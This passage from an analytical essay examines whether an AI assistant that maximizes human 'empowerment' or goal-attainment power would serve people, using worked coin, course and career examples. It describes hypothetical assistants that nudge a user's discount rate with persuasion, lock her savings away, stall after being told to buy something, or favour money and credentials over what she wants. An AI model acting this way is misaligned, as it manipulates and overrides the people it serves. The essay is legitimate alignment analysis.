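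Kreps therefore gives the defenders a good reason to value options whose use nobody can yet predict. But the longer menu is valuable to the diner only because she will eventually order from it. If she never ordered, she would get none of the 10 units.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) later extended this model to people who sometimes prefer commitment, meaning they would rather have fewer options. Someone trying to eat less sugar may choose a restaurant because it has no dessert menu. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would count the missing desserts as a loss. It would also count a loss for the protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree.

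*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to decisions that people make repeatedly, such as how much to spend and save. A person does not know how strongly she will want to consume in the future, which gives her a reason to keep money available. The paper represents her preferences with Bellman equations, in which a decision's value is what it brings now plus the value of the choices it leaves for later. Maximizing empowerment resembles solving such an equation without the term for what the decision brings now.

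### Giving control back to the person

Cannell says that optimizing for a person's empowerment today is identical to optimizing for her long-term values today. Suppose she is saving for a trip she wants to take in ten years. For nine years, saving serves both objectives. In the tenth year, taking the trip serves her values, but keeping the money for some later purpose preserves more empowerment. If she optimizes for empowerment, she misses the trip, and the same thing will happen the year after.

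An agent that maximizes reward gathers options and then uses them, as Turner's agent does when it settles on an outcome and Kreps's diner does when she orders. An agent that maximizes empowerment has no stage at which it uses its options. The defenders' best answer is that the assistant doesn't need one, because the person can use the options herself. Cannell argues that an AI seeking someone's empowerment would also want her to have power over the AI, so she would not have to negotiate with it for permission to use them. The assistant could help the school-leaver get into college, and she could then become a nurse.

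This defense works if the assistant adds to what a person has and leaves her choices alone. Byrnes had no objection to an AI that gathers resources on Monday and hands them over permanently on Tuesday. The Empower coding assistant also comes fairly close to meeting this condition, since it writes predictable code and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

Cannell writes that, for a powerful assistant, using clever words to influence people toward greater future empowerment "seems like fairly low hanging fruit". He denies that the AI would have any incentive to change a person's long-term goals, but accepts that it may have an incentive to change her discount rate to match its own. This is a large concession, because her discount rate helps determine when she spends. A woman could want to take a trip as much as ever, yet become willing to postpone it every year.

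In reply to Byrnes's worry about brainwashing, Cannell says that an AI smarter than people could produce wealth for them more effectively than it could turn them into better earners. That removes one reason for changing what people want. But spending the wealth would still lower their empowerment, so the AI would have a reason to discourage it.

An assistant that managed her money might not need to persuade her at all. Permanently freezing her account would leave her with 0 bits of empowerment, but a temporary lock can leave her empowerment unchanged. Suppose the assistant puts her savings into a pension that she cannot touch for 20 years, and measures her empowerment over a 30-year horizon. The state records only her balance, and once the lock ends she can immediately spend as much as she likes. Thirty years from now she could still have any balance from the full amount down to nothing,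 so the lock does not lower her empowerment. It also keeps her empowerment high during the 20 years by stopping her from spending. The assistant therefore has a reason to lock the money away, even if she would have enjoyed it most during those years.

Even an assistant that gave no advice and restricted nothing would have to decide what to work on. It would have a reason to find its user a second degree course, fill in the application and arrange the funding, but no comparable reason to plan a holiday. She could still go on holiday, but she would have to organize it herself, while the degree would need only her signature. Nobody has measured how much this difference in effort would change what people choose.

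## The proposal to correct the measure

The objection that maximizing empowerment favors accumulation may apply only to particular formulas for measuring empowerment. On this view, a designer whose assistant objects to a holiday should change the formula and keep the aim of empowering people. The assistant could give less weight to the distant future, count goals instead of states, or partly consider what the person probably wants. Each change gives a definite answer for a person with a few coins.

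### Matching the person's own impatience

Cannell suggested tuning the assistant's discount rate to match the person's own. If someone cares little about what she could do in thirty years, her assistant would then give those options equally little weight.

Suppose she spends a coin with probability one half at each step until she has none left. While her coins last, each choice has two equally likely results, so it carries 1 bit of information about her next balance. A simplified form of effective empowerment adds up these bits, multiplying by a discount factor *γ* for every step of delay. The total for *w* coins is

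*V*(*w*) = 1 + *γ* · [½*V*(*w*) + ½*V*(*w* − 1)], with *V*(0) = 0

The 1 represents the choice she has now, and the bracket averages over the two balances she may have next. The table shows how many bits each coin adds, which is also the option loss from spending it.

| Discount factor | First coin | Second coin | Third coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
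| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant with a low discount factor places little value on her keeping her third coin. But no discount factor makes any of these numbers negative, so the assistant never has a reason to favor spending. Even at a factor of 0, where only her next choice counts, it favors her keeping the last coin, because without a coin she has no choice to make.

Discounting can reverse the assistant's advice about investments, but not about enjoyment. For example, a person with only one coin could spend it on the training course, which later pays back two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant recommends the course if she waits no more than five steps for the money. With a factor of 0.5, it advises against the course even if she waits only one step. It advises against buying a meal in both cases. An assistant that copied an impatient person's discount factor could therefore tell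 her neither to invest her coin nor to spend it on enjoyment.

Cannell describes the adjustment as trading options in the distant future for options in the near future. An impatient person wants a meal, but the assistant gives more weight to her being able to have one soon. Cannell also warned against taking the adjustment too far. His main argument depends on long-term plans converging, and heavy discounting undermines that argument.

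A fixed horizon has similar problems. Stephen Zhao, the commenter who raised the submarine trip, saw no easy way to choose the horizon and expected odd results near the cutoff. If the measure covers exactly ten years, for example, a pension that pays out a month before the cutoff counts in full, while one that pays out a month after it doesn't count at all. Zhao thought the cutoff might have to adapt to the situation to avoid this.

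### Counting goals instead of states

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham replace empowerment with a different measure. They object that empowerment is a quantity of information, which has no clear meaning in terms of people getting what they want. Their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposes measuring how well a person could attain each of many goals she might have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), also by Heitzig and Potham, revises this measure of goal-attainment power and derives it from a list of axioms. Their assistant still does not estimate which goal a person actually has.

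A goal here is a set of states in which the person would have what she wanted. The first equation of the 2026 version gives her capability *C* to attain one goal from a state *s*:

- *C*(*s*) = 1 if *s* already satisfies the goal.
- *C*(*s*) = 0 if *s* does not satisfy it and nothing can happen afterwards.
- Otherwise, *C*(*s*) = *γ*ₕ × the expected value of *C* at the next step.

The factor *γ*ₕ is slightly below 1 and lowers her capability for every step she has to wait. The expected value accounts for chance, what other people and the assistant do, and a model of how she would act if she had this goal, including her mistakes. So *C* is the probability that she would attain the goal, discounted for delay.

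The second equation combines all her possible goals into one score in bits:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*)^*ζ*

If she can attain any one of *k* goals immediately and with certainty, she scores log₂ *k*, as with empowerment. The exponent *ζ* must be greater than 1, so that goals she can reliably attain count for more. For example, if she chooses between two restaurants that each serve one known dish, she can have either dish for certain. If the cook at each restaurant instead tosses a coin to decide between two dishes, she can have any of four dishes with probability one half. With *ζ* = 1, the sum is 2 in both cases. With *ζ* = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favor, the sums are 2 and 1, so she scores 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second.

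She now has one coin, which she can keep or spend on a meal or a concert. Either purchase is final. The table uses *γ*ₕ = 0.9 and *ζ* = 2.

| | Holding the coin | After the meal |
|---|---|---|
| *C* for still having the coin | 1 | 0 |
| *C* for having the meal | 0.9 | 1 |
| *C* for going to the concert | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 2.62 | 1 |
| Score *I* (bits) | 1.39 | 0 |

The meal lowers her score on the new measure by 1.39 bits, not much less than the 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment she would lose. The new measure counts the meal as a goal attained, but it counts holding a coin the same way. Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one possible goal. Their neutrality axiom also makes the score depend on how attainable her goals are, not on which goals they are. As with empowerment, a woman robbed of her last coin therefore scores the same as one who has just eaten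 the meal.

If someone has more than one coin, her score can rise when she spends one, depending on how the designer describes the goals. Suppose she has two coins and the goals are still having a coin, having eaten a meal and having been to a concert. She can satisfy several of these at once. Before she spends anything, the sum is again 2.62 and her score is 1.39 bits. After the meal, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.81 = 2.81 and her score rises to 1.49 bits, because a meal she has had counts for slightly more than one she could have next. Empowerment cannot give this result here because it counts only what she could still do. The 2025 version of goal-attainment power could not give it either, because it did not allow goals that stay attained.

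If each goal is instead one exact state, such as having one coin left and having eaten one meal, she scores 2.20 bits with two coins, and the same meal lowers her score to 1.39. Changing how the goals are described therefore turns a gain of 0.10 bits into a loss of 0.81. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the list of goals can distort the score, for example when a designer divides some goals more finely than others. An appendix suggests fixing this by making every state a goal, which would bring the penalty back in this example. Spending the last coin lowers her score under either description.

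Goal-attainment power also puts a limit on how many options are worth gathering. People make more mistakes when they have more to choose from, and the model of her behavior allows for this. If each option leads to a different outcome, the best number of options is

*k* = (*e*^*β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1)

where *β* describes how reliably she picks the option she wants. With *ζ* = 2, the best number is about 6 when *β* is 2 and about 147 when *β* is 5. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would offer her as many options as it could. This answers the worry about endless accumulation in part, but the limit comes from her tendency to make mistakes, and a person who never made any would have no limit at all.

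### Orders to spend

Because *C* depends on what the assistant would do, an assistant that controls the coin has a reason to obey her. If it would never buy her the meal or the ticket, she could attain only the goal of holding the coin, and she would score 0 bits. If it would buy whichever one she asked for, she would score 1.39 bits.

It might still ask her to confirm. Heitzig and Potham analyze a person who wants the assistant to do either A or B, and who gives the wrong instruction by mistake with probability *ε* each time. Before she speaks, the assistant commits itself to acting once she has given the same instruction *k* times in a row. If she contradicts herself, she has to start again. Her capability to attain either goal is then

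*C* = *γ*ᵏ(1 − *ε*)ᵏ / (1 − *γ*ᵏ[1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ − *ε*ᵏ])

with *γ* standing for *γ*ₕ. The top line is the probability that she gets all *k* instructions right, reduced for the *k* steps they take. The square bracket is the probability that she contradicts herself. With *γ* = 0.99 and mistakes one time in ten, her capability is 0.891 if the assistant acts on one instruction, 0.964 if it requires two and 0.958 if it requires three. So it asks her once whether she is sure, and then obeys.

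This is an improvement on the assistant that the critics describe, but it depends on the assistant having committed in advance. Once she has asked for the meal, buying it reduces her power from 1.39 bits to 0, while waiting one more step keeps it at 1.39, provided that the assistant will obey later. An assistant that decided afresh at every step could therefore keep delaying. Heitzig and Potham argue that the assistant would choose to bind itself if it could, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond. Their result about confirmation also assumes that the assistant considers only the power she has while giving instructions, not the power she has left after the purchase.

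An assistant that does care about her later power would do best if she never gave the order. Heitzig and Potham expect such an assistant to withhold the means of self-harm from a person who would probably use them, because the harm would reduce that person's later power. Spending her last coin also reduces her later power, so the same reasoning could make the assistant slow to mention a cheap flight.

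When the assistant acts without an order, it picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(*βᵣQ*), where *Q* is the long-term power the action leads to and *βᵣ* sets how strongly the assistant maximizes. It therefore sometimes chooses an action with a lower *Q*. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because any measure of power will probably miss something important. If the assistant looked only at the immediate result in the one-coin example, it would keep the coin 57% of the time with *βᵣ* = 1 and 90% of the time with *βᵣ* = 3. Its exceptions would be random, so it would buy the concert ticket as often as the meal, even for someone who was hungry and disliked music.

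### Power over a lifetime

The assistant's full objective, *L*, combines a person's power at different times. A separate step combines the power of different people, but with one person and the simplest settings this step changes nothing. If the future is certain and delays do not matter, the objective for one person is

*L* = −log₂(2^(−*ηI*₁) + 2^(−*ηI*₂) + …)

where *I*₁ is her power at the first step, *I*₂ her power at the second, and so on. The number *η* sets how much the assistant dislikes uneven power over time. With *η* = 1, each term acts as a cost. A step with 0 bits costs 1, a step with 1 bit costs ½, and a step with 2 bits costs ¼.

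A person with 1 bit now and 1 bit later has a total cost of 1. A person with 2 bits now and 0 later has a total cost of 1.25, so the assistant prefers steady power even though both people have 2 bits in total. With a thousand bits now and 0 later, the total cost would still be slightly more than 1. No surplus today can make up for having no choices later, which strongly protects people from running out of money.

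The same formula makes the assistant less concerned about spending by people who have many coins. If every balance counts as a goal and delays do not matter, a person with *w* coins who can spend any number of them at once scores log₂(*w* + 1) bits and has a cost of 1/(*w* + 1) per step. Going from three coins to two adds 0.08 to this cost, while spending the last coin adds 0.5, six times as much. In bits, the loss from spending the last coin is only 2.4 times the loss from going from three to two.

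The objective still rates steady power of 2 bits above steady power of 1 bit, and a person who never spends keeps her power high and steady. The life-cycle model of saving spreads a person's spending over her life, while this objective spreads out her ability to spend, which she can have every year without using it.

The assistant's advice can also depend on how the designer models what happens after she spends her last coin. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, holding one coin forever at 1.39 bits has a total penalty of about 3.8. If she buys the meal and then lives on with nothing left to choose, the penalty is 1 at every step, or 10 in total after discounting, so the assistant would have her keep the coin. If the designer instead marks the meal as a final state, the sum stops there with a total penalty of 1, so the assistant would have her buy the meal now.

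This reversal happens because the formula treats the end of the model as if no disempowerment could follow. A robbery marked as final would produce the same reversal, so the formula gives no credit to the meal itself. A designer can avoid the problem by letting life continue after the purchase, which restores the penalty on spending the last coin. In another example, Heitzig and Potham similarly let the person live on after someone destroys the assistant.

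### Estimating what she wants after all

Cannell also suggested keeping empowerment for the long run and adding a learned model of short-term wants. At a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant would then approve of her spending her third coin on a meal if the model valued the meal at more than 1.22 bits, or her last coin if it valued the meal at more than 1.82 bits. A hungry person's meal could exceed these thresholds, but a fixed credit for every treat could not ensure that it would.

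Someone would still have to decide how many bits of empowerment a given amount of enjoyment is worth. That decision can greatly affect what an assistant does. The lunar lander copilot, for example, hovered when the weight on empowerment was too high.

The proposal also misses long-term wants until they are close to being satisfied. For example, a woman might be willing to give up two years' pay to write a novel, even though she wants only to have written it. The lost pay would reduce her empowerment from the first month, but a model of her short-term wants would not include the finished book until she had nearly completed it. The assistant could therefore advise her against starting the novel, but encourage her to finish the last chapter if she started it anyway.

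Zhao considered a design that switches between empowering a person and inferring her goal, with another module to detect when she means to commit herself. This design would suit the novelist if the module recognized her decision at the start. But Zhao thought it would run into the other known difficulties of alignment and did not recommend it.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a smoother combination as a middle ground between their approach and the assistance game. The assistant would start out ignorant of her goals, learn from what she does, and weight each goal by how likely she is to have it. The score becomes

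*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *p* · *C*(*s*)^*ζ*

where *p* is the weight on each goal. In the one-coin example, let *p* be the weight on the meal and split the rest equally between the concert and keeping the coin. With *γ*ₕ = 0.9 and *ζ* = 2, the sum is 0.905 − 0.095*p* while she holds the coin and *p* after she has eaten. Eating raises her score once *p* is above 0.905/1.095, or about 83%.

This threshold is high. An assistant that bought the most likely thing would choose the meal at any weight above a third. The threshold also depends heavily on how much is lost by waiting. It is about 45% if *γ*ₕ is 0.5 and 98% if *γ*ₕ is 0.99. When the steps are short and almost nothing is lost by waiting, the assistant has to be nearly certain before it favors the meal, and if it learns nothing in the meantime, it will wait again at the next step.

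A direct request can supply that certainty. Suppose the three goals start out equally likely, and she asks for what she wants 90% of the time and for each of the other two things 5% of the time. A single request for the meal then raises its weight to 90%, which is enough. When she asks for something, the assistant can need little more than the request to infer her goal.

Suggesting a holiday she has not asked for is harder, because the assistant would have to infer from her behavior that she wants one. This brings back the difficulties that led researchers to leave goals out. To allow for changes of mind, Heitzig and Potham include a rate at which the assistant unlearns old estimates of her goals. Depending on how fast it learns and unlearns, the assistant can range from ignoring her goals to only inferring and serving them.

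They also mention using long-term power as a limit within which the assistant would infer and serve a person's goals. One version, intended for the power of humanity as a whole, forbids actions that would leave power below its present level in the long run. Applied to a single person with one coin and no income, it would forbid spending the coin on a meal. In the original example with a three-step horizon, a lower floor of 1 bit would let a person with three coins spend two of them, but not the last. The designer would also have to decide where to set the floor.

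If a person must go on living after she spends her last coin, therefore, neither discounting nor unweighted goal-attainment power removes the penalty for spending it. A purchase can raise her score only if the assistant also estimates what she wants, as it does with Cannell's short-term model or with weighted goals. This counts against Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis that an assistant could be both useful and safe without knowing people's actual goals, at least if being useful includes helping people enjoy what they have.

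All of this evidence is theoretical. The 2026 paper proves its results for small models with a few states and presents several other expectations, such as the one about self-harm, as hypotheses without formal analysis. Heitzig and Potham leave tests of the approach and methods for estimating the measure in large environments to a companion paper, and they call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

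## The objection that many goals are both means and ends

According to the charge of accumulation bias, the assistant would favor goals that are means and neglect goals that are ends. But some goals are both, such as a chemistry degree that gives a student more options and that she enjoys working toward. If most of what people care about is like this, an assistant that maximized their empowerment would also bring them a good deal of enjoyment without aiming at it.

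### Wanting something for itself and for its results

Philosophers noticed early that some goods are both means and ends. In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, reprinted in *The Complete Plato*, Glaucon divides goods into three classes. The first is harmless pleasures, which people welcome for their own sake although nothing follows from them. The second includes knowledge, sight and health, which people want both for themselves and for their results. The third includes exercise, medicine and making money, which people find disagreeable and choose only for the rewards.

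Because empowerment depends only on results, an assistant that maximizes it would value knowledge in the same way as making money and would ignore the pleasure of knowing something. Glaucon's list shows that a good can be both a means and an end, but it doesn't show how many goods are both.

The list also assigns each activity to a class, although people do the same activity for different reasons. Glaucon thinks nobody would choose exercise for its own sake, but *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) begins with someone who wakes up wanting to run two miles just to be out running. Another runner might do it for her health, and a third because running is one way of getting exercise. One runner can have several of these reasons at once. So "means" and "end" describe a person's reasons for doing something, and the same run makes her equally fit whichever reason she has.

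In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argues that philosophers often confuse two questions. One is whether a thing's goodness comes from the thing itself or from another source. The other is whether people value it for its own sake or for the sake of something else. People can want a thing for its own sake even if all its goodness comes from circumstances.

Her best-known example, which Tucker quotes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, is a mink coat. Nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold. Yet people who want a mink would not accept a plastic parka, even a warmer one. Someone might list the mink with travel and peace of mind among the things he has always wanted. An assistant that maximized a shopper's empowerment would recommend the parka, because it lets the shopper go out in worse weather and leaves her with more money.

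Tucker denies that the coat has any value as an end. On one common account, a thing has value as an end only if that value does not depend on the value of something else. The coat is good partly because it keeps people warm, so its value depends on the value of warmth. Tucker reaches the same result on two other accounts and concludes that such objects have sentimental value instead.

If Tucker is right, fewer things are good as ends than Korsgaard believed. But his argument concerns the kind of value the coat has, while the shopper's disappointment with her parka depends on how she values the coat. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, distinguishes the kind of value a thing has from the way someone values it, and allows any combination of the two. For example, money is valuable as a means, but a miser values it for its own sake.

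Langton also describes an attitude that fits neither half of the division. Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, not for its own sake or for anything it does. Suppose a jeweler offers, today only, to exchange it for a ring that would sell for twice as much. An assistant that maximized Rudolph's empowerment would have him accept, because he could still wear a ring or sell it, and selling it would give him more to spend.

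Korsgaard argues that the same confusion leads to another mistake, the view that anything good because it is pleasant is merely a means to pleasure. This mistake matters for Cannell's proposal to add a model of short-term wants to the assistant's objective. If the model recorded a concert only as a quantity of pleasure, the assistant could replace the concert with anything equally pleasant, even though the person wanted to hear the music.

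Friendship matters more to most people than coats and rings. On Walker's reading in *Aristotle on the Utility and Choiceworthiness of Friends*, Aristotle can consistently hold that the best friends are worth choosing for their own sake and explain their worth by their usefulness, because a friend's usefulness can be part of what makes him worth choosing for his own sake. But Aristotle meant that a friend is useful in helping a good person to be aware of himself. Unlike lending that person a car, this need not add to the states he can reach.

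### How useful activities become ends

John Dewey thought that people acquire many of their ends by acting first and noticing what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* recounts his example of a newborn who cries from hunger, at first with no purpose. The child notices that crying leads to being fed and can then cry for that purpose. Dewey believed that education can similarly direct children's restless energy toward skills and interests.

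This gives some support to empowering people. If a woman discovers what she wants partly by trying things, an assistant that opens up more activities to her may help her find new goals.

Dewey also thought that enjoying something makes it more useful. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he argues that arithmetic, like poetry, should at some time be enjoyed for its own sake. Someone who has never enjoyed it that way will get less out of it when she needs it for something else. Similarly, Schmidtz says that a person who eats broccoli for the taste might be healthier than one who eats it for her health.

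If Dewey and Schmidtz are right, an assistant concerned only with usefulness would still have a reason to want her to like arithmetic and broccoli. But these are claims about how people behave, so they need behavioral evidence. Schmidtz says only that someone might be healthier this way.

Dewey made the distinction between means and ends even less sharp. McDonald, a commentator on Dewey's theory of value, quotes his view that a person shows how much he values an end by "the care he devotes to obtaining and using the means". By this test, a woman who says she longs to sail around the world but never learns to handle a boat does not value the voyage very much.

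So caring about an end includes caring about the means, but the two are still not interchangeable. If the woman maintains a boat for the sake of the voyage, she will be disappointed when it never leaves the harbor, but she might be happy to make the voyage in a borrowed boat. Some means, such as the overtime she worked to pay for the boat, are not part of the end at all.

Having ends can itself be useful, as the title of Frankfurt's *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992) suggests. The essay starts from the familiar picture in which a means gets its value from the end it serves. Schmidtz credits Frankfurt with suggesting that people may look for things to live for to avoid boredom. He also quotes Frankfurt's argument that nobody can work out how to live without already caring about something. An assistant can give a person many options, but she has no reason to pick any of them until she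 cares about something.

Schmidtz uses the example of Kate to explain how a person can choose what to care about. As a teenager, she wants a career but has no particular one in mind. She decides to become a surgeon, and eventually she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a "maieutic" end, from the word for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends.

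Schmidtz argues that Kate need not always be pursuing surgery as a means to having a career, because her reason for choosing an end can differ from her later reason for pursuing it. Once she has settled on surgery, she no longer needs to find a career, just as a driver whose car was rolling down a hill no longer needs to chase it once she has secured it. She can still value having a career, as the driver still values her car.

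Kate's example shows that something useful can become an end in itself, but it also raises a problem for an assistant that maximizes empowerment. Kate achieves her teenage goal by settling on one career, which usually means giving up others. The assistant would have the same reason to keep her undecided as it had to keep the school-leaver a student forever, even though Kate wants to stop being undecided.

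Schmidtz's observation that having something to live for can help people survive offers a partial answer. A dead person has 0 bits of empowerment, so the assistant would have some reason to help Kate find a purpose. But it would have no reason to favor surgery over any other purpose that kept her alive and left her with as many options.

One idea in Korsgaard's essay could help the defenders of empowerment more. She defends the view, which she attributes to Kant, that rational choice can make a thing good. An assistant that protects a person's ability to choose would then protect a source of value. Langton disputes this reading of Kant. In her view, he thought happiness good mainly when a person deserves it. But even if Korsgaard is right, this kind of value depends on people choosing things. A woman who postpones her voyage every year can still choose it, but she has not given it the value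 that choosing it would bring.

### Meals, rest and celebrations as upkeep

The overlap between means and ends also applies to spending. In the earlier coin example, a meal could at best leave a person's empowerment unchanged, because she never got hungry. Suppose instead that she has three coins and will be too ill to do anything for the next three days unless she eats tonight. As before, the horizon is three steps and she can spend at most one coin at each step after tonight.

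| Tonight | Coins left | Empowerment tomorrow (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No dinner | 3 | 0 |
| Plain dinner, one coin | 2 | 1.58 |
| Good dinner, two coins | 1 | 1 |

The assistant would therefore tell her to eat. If she goes without dinner, she keeps all three coins but cannot use them. Sleep, medicine, heating and a coat also keep people able to act. An assistant that opposed spending on these things would be bad at maximizing empowerment, so the charge that it would have people save and never spend does not apply to much of ordinary life.

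Rest is also upkeep, so if a week by the sea prevents a tired woman from becoming ill, the assistant has a reason to book it. A birthday party can maintain friendships she may rely on later, which is close to Cannell's point that an evening out turns money into social ties. A critic who counts every holiday and party as a loss of empowerment overlooks the empowerment people lose when they never rest or see their friends.

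But the assistant would favor whatever keeps her capable with the fewest resources. It would prefer a plain dinner to a good one, however much she would enjoy the good one. If her first week by the sea restores her completely, the assistant would have no reason to book a second. It might also see little point in a last dinner with a dying friend, because the friendship will soon add nothing to what she can do.

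### Choosing between two courses

People often choose between two versions of the same good. Schmidtz's runner could exercise on a stationary bicycle instead, and might consider her knees, the time it takes and whether the noise would bother the neighbors. An assistant that maximized her empowerment could consider her knees and her time, since both affect what she can do later. It would ignore her enjoyment of being outdoors unless this made her more likely to keep exercising.

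The consequences are larger when a student chooses a course. She can study accounting, which would qualify her for eight kinds of work, or history, which would qualify her for four. She loves history and finds accounting dull, so she is more likely to finish the history course. If she drops out of either, only one kind of work will be open to her.

| | Accounting | History |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of work open if she finishes | 8 | 4 |
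| Empowerment if she finishes (bits) | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that she finishes | 50% | 90% |
| Average empowerment afterwards (bits) | 1.5 | 1.8 |

With these numbers, the assistant recommends history because she enjoys it. This is how Dewey's and Schmidtz's claims about enjoyment could help her. But if her chance of finishing accounting rose above 60%, the assistant would recommend accounting instead.

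Her love of history affects the result only by changing her chance of finishing. If she is conscientious and would certainly finish either course, accounting scores 3 bits and history 2, so the assistant would recommend accounting even if it would make her miserable for three years. It would recommend history to a student with the same tastes who drops out of anything she dislikes.

The overlap between means and ends does not remove the accumulation bias. The assistant no longer favors study over enjoyment in general, since many people enjoy studying, but it still favors the more useful course over the one a student loves more. Unweighted goal-attainment power would not correct this, because it gives equal weight to the goals of having studied accounting and having studied history.

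How often this matters depends on how closely usefulness and enjoyment go together. If they were unrelated, the more useful of two courses would also be the student's favorite half the time, but the most useful of twenty would be her favorite only one time in twenty. If people tend to enjoy what is useful to them, the most useful course would be her favorite more often. An assistant that gave her more courses to choose from could therefore make its recommendation less likely to match her favorite.

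Defenders could reply that she may come to love accounting. Schmidtz believes that adopting an end often changes a person's attitude to it. A student unsure what to study may choose philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself. He suggests that his own devotion to writing may have helped him get a university job, and that he may have known it could bring such benefits when he began to develop it.

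An assistant that maximized empowerment would have a reason to encourage the same change in the student, because every increase of ten percentage points in her chance of finishing accounting would raise her average empowerment by 0.3 bits. Helping her find an interesting side to accounting is much milder than the rewriting of desires that Steiner feared, and people often do it for themselves.

According to Schmidtz, a reflective person judges such changes in her preferences by whether they would serve the ends she has now, and tries to become the sort of person she wants to be. The student might be glad to develop a taste for accounting, or she might see it as giving up the life she wanted, and the assistant would not know which.

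The bias also affects how people practice something they already love, and when they stop. A pianist who knows 15 pieces and can play one of them or none each evening has 16 options, or 4 bits of empowerment. Learning another piece would add about 0.09 bits. Playing an old favorite would add nothing, but if she was about to forget it, playing it would prevent a loss of about 0.09 bits.

The assistant would therefore have her play her favorite just often enough to remember it, and spend the rest of her time learning new pieces. Suppose that one week she had time only to practice the favorite or to learn a new piece, and would forget the favorite if she didn't practice it. She would know 15 pieces either way, so the assistant would be indifferent between the two, even if she had loved the favorite for twenty years and had never heard the new piece.

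## Whether wealth, credentials and status are neutral among ways of living

An assistant that does not know what a person wants can still look for things that would help with most of what she might want. Although it takes no side between someone who wants to pray and someone who wants to get rich, its help will consist largely of money, qualifications and useful contacts, which some ways of living need far more than others.

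### From unknown goals to money

Researchers who favor empowerment have always been open about its connection to money and social status. Klyubin and colleagues used both as examples from the start, and Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* includes them among the things an empowering AI would help people attain.

Suppose an assistant's model contains 24 ways a woman's life could turn out, and she will end up with exactly one. Some cost money, some require a qualification, and some depend on other people knowing and trusting her.

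| What the outcome requires | Number of outcomes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | Her life continues as it is |
| Money | 7 | Living on a boat |
| A qualification | 2 | Working as a nurse |
| Money and a qualification | 6 | Opening a dental practice |
| Contacts | 1 | Leading the village choir |
| Money and contacts | 3 | Running a gallery |
| All three | 4 | Founding a clinic |

At the start only one outcome is open to her, so her empowerment is 0 bits. Money would raise the number to 8 (3 bits), a qualification to 3 (1.58 bits) and contacts to 2 (1 bit), so the assistant first helps her earn money. Once she has money, a qualification would raise the number from 8 to 16, because it also opens the outcomes that require both money and a qualification. Contacts would raise it only to 12. The assistant therefore helps her get the qualification next and the contacts last, which brings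 her to 24 outcomes, or 4.58 bits.

These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect a similar order in real life. Money can buy many unrelated things, and she can keep it until she decides what to buy. A qualification has fewer uses, but they include jobs that money alone can't buy. Working as a nurse also doesn't use up her nursing degree, so the assistant has less reason to discourage her from using it. Status and contacts matter when the outcome depends on someone else's decision, such as whom to hire or elect. Cannell argues that agents in general exercise much of their control through others, so they have a reason to seek status and influence.

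The order also depends on which outcomes the model treats as distinct. Suppose the model leaves out the choir and records which of her ten neighbors becomes her closest friend. She can now reach 11 outcomes with contacts alone, compared with 8 with money. The assistant would therefore have her start by getting to know the neighbors, but only because the model describes friendships in more detail.

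In practice, a model would probably represent money and work in more detail than other parts of life. Shops list their products and employers list their vacancies, but there are no similar records of friendships. A model built from such records might distinguish thousands of purchases and jobs while treating "has good friends" as a single outcome.

Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the list of possible goals from what large language models have learned about people's goals in general. This would avoid collecting data about each user's goals, but the assistant would inherit any gaps or biases in the language model's understanding of human life. They warn that a poor choice of goals, or of how much detail to include, could produce a convenient but inaccurate model.

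### Money that pays other people

Money might also matter more than the earlier coin examples suggest. In a footnote to their discussion of how an assistant should divide resources between people, Heitzig and Potham remark that a person's power might plausibly rise in proportion to their money if it can pay others to make independent choices in that person's favor.

Suppose each coin hires a helper who will do whichever of two jobs the woman prefers. Two helpers give her four combinations of jobs, three give her eight, and ten give her 1,024. Each extra coin doubles the number of combinations, which adds one full bit. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which she could only keep or spend her coins.

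| Coins | Power if she can keep or spend them (bits) | Power if each hires a helper (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 1,000 |

When people can use coins to hire helpers, the thousandth coin adds as much to their power as the first. An assistant that maximized this kind of power would object just as strongly to a rich person spending a coin on pleasure as to a poor person doing so.

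Heitzig and Potham's full objective, which protects a person's last options most strongly, would still penalize the loss of a coin far less for the rich person than for someone with only one. If each coin is worth one bit, going from ten coins to nine adds about 0.001 to the penalty it assigns to each step, while going from one to none adds 0.5.

This result also depends on how much detail the model records. If it records only how many helpers did the first job, not which ones, ten coins give her 11 outcomes instead of 1,024. Her power is then 3.46 bits, the same as if she could only keep or spend her coins.

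### The same advice for a monk, a parent and an entrepreneur

Imagine three people who each have enough to live on but no savings, qualifications or useful contacts. One wants to start a clinic. Another wants to spend her evenings with her daughter, who will leave home in ten years. The third wants to enter a monastery, where he will own nothing. The assistant knows none of this and uses the 24-outcome model for all three.

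It therefore tells each of them to earn money, then study, then meet people. Suppose each step takes two years of evenings, and the man would not enter the monastery until he had finished.

| | Entrepreneur | Parent | Future monk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in empowerment | 4.58 bits | 4.58 bits | 4.58 bits |
| Without the advice | Can never start the clinic | Ten years of evenings with her daughter | Enters the monastery now |
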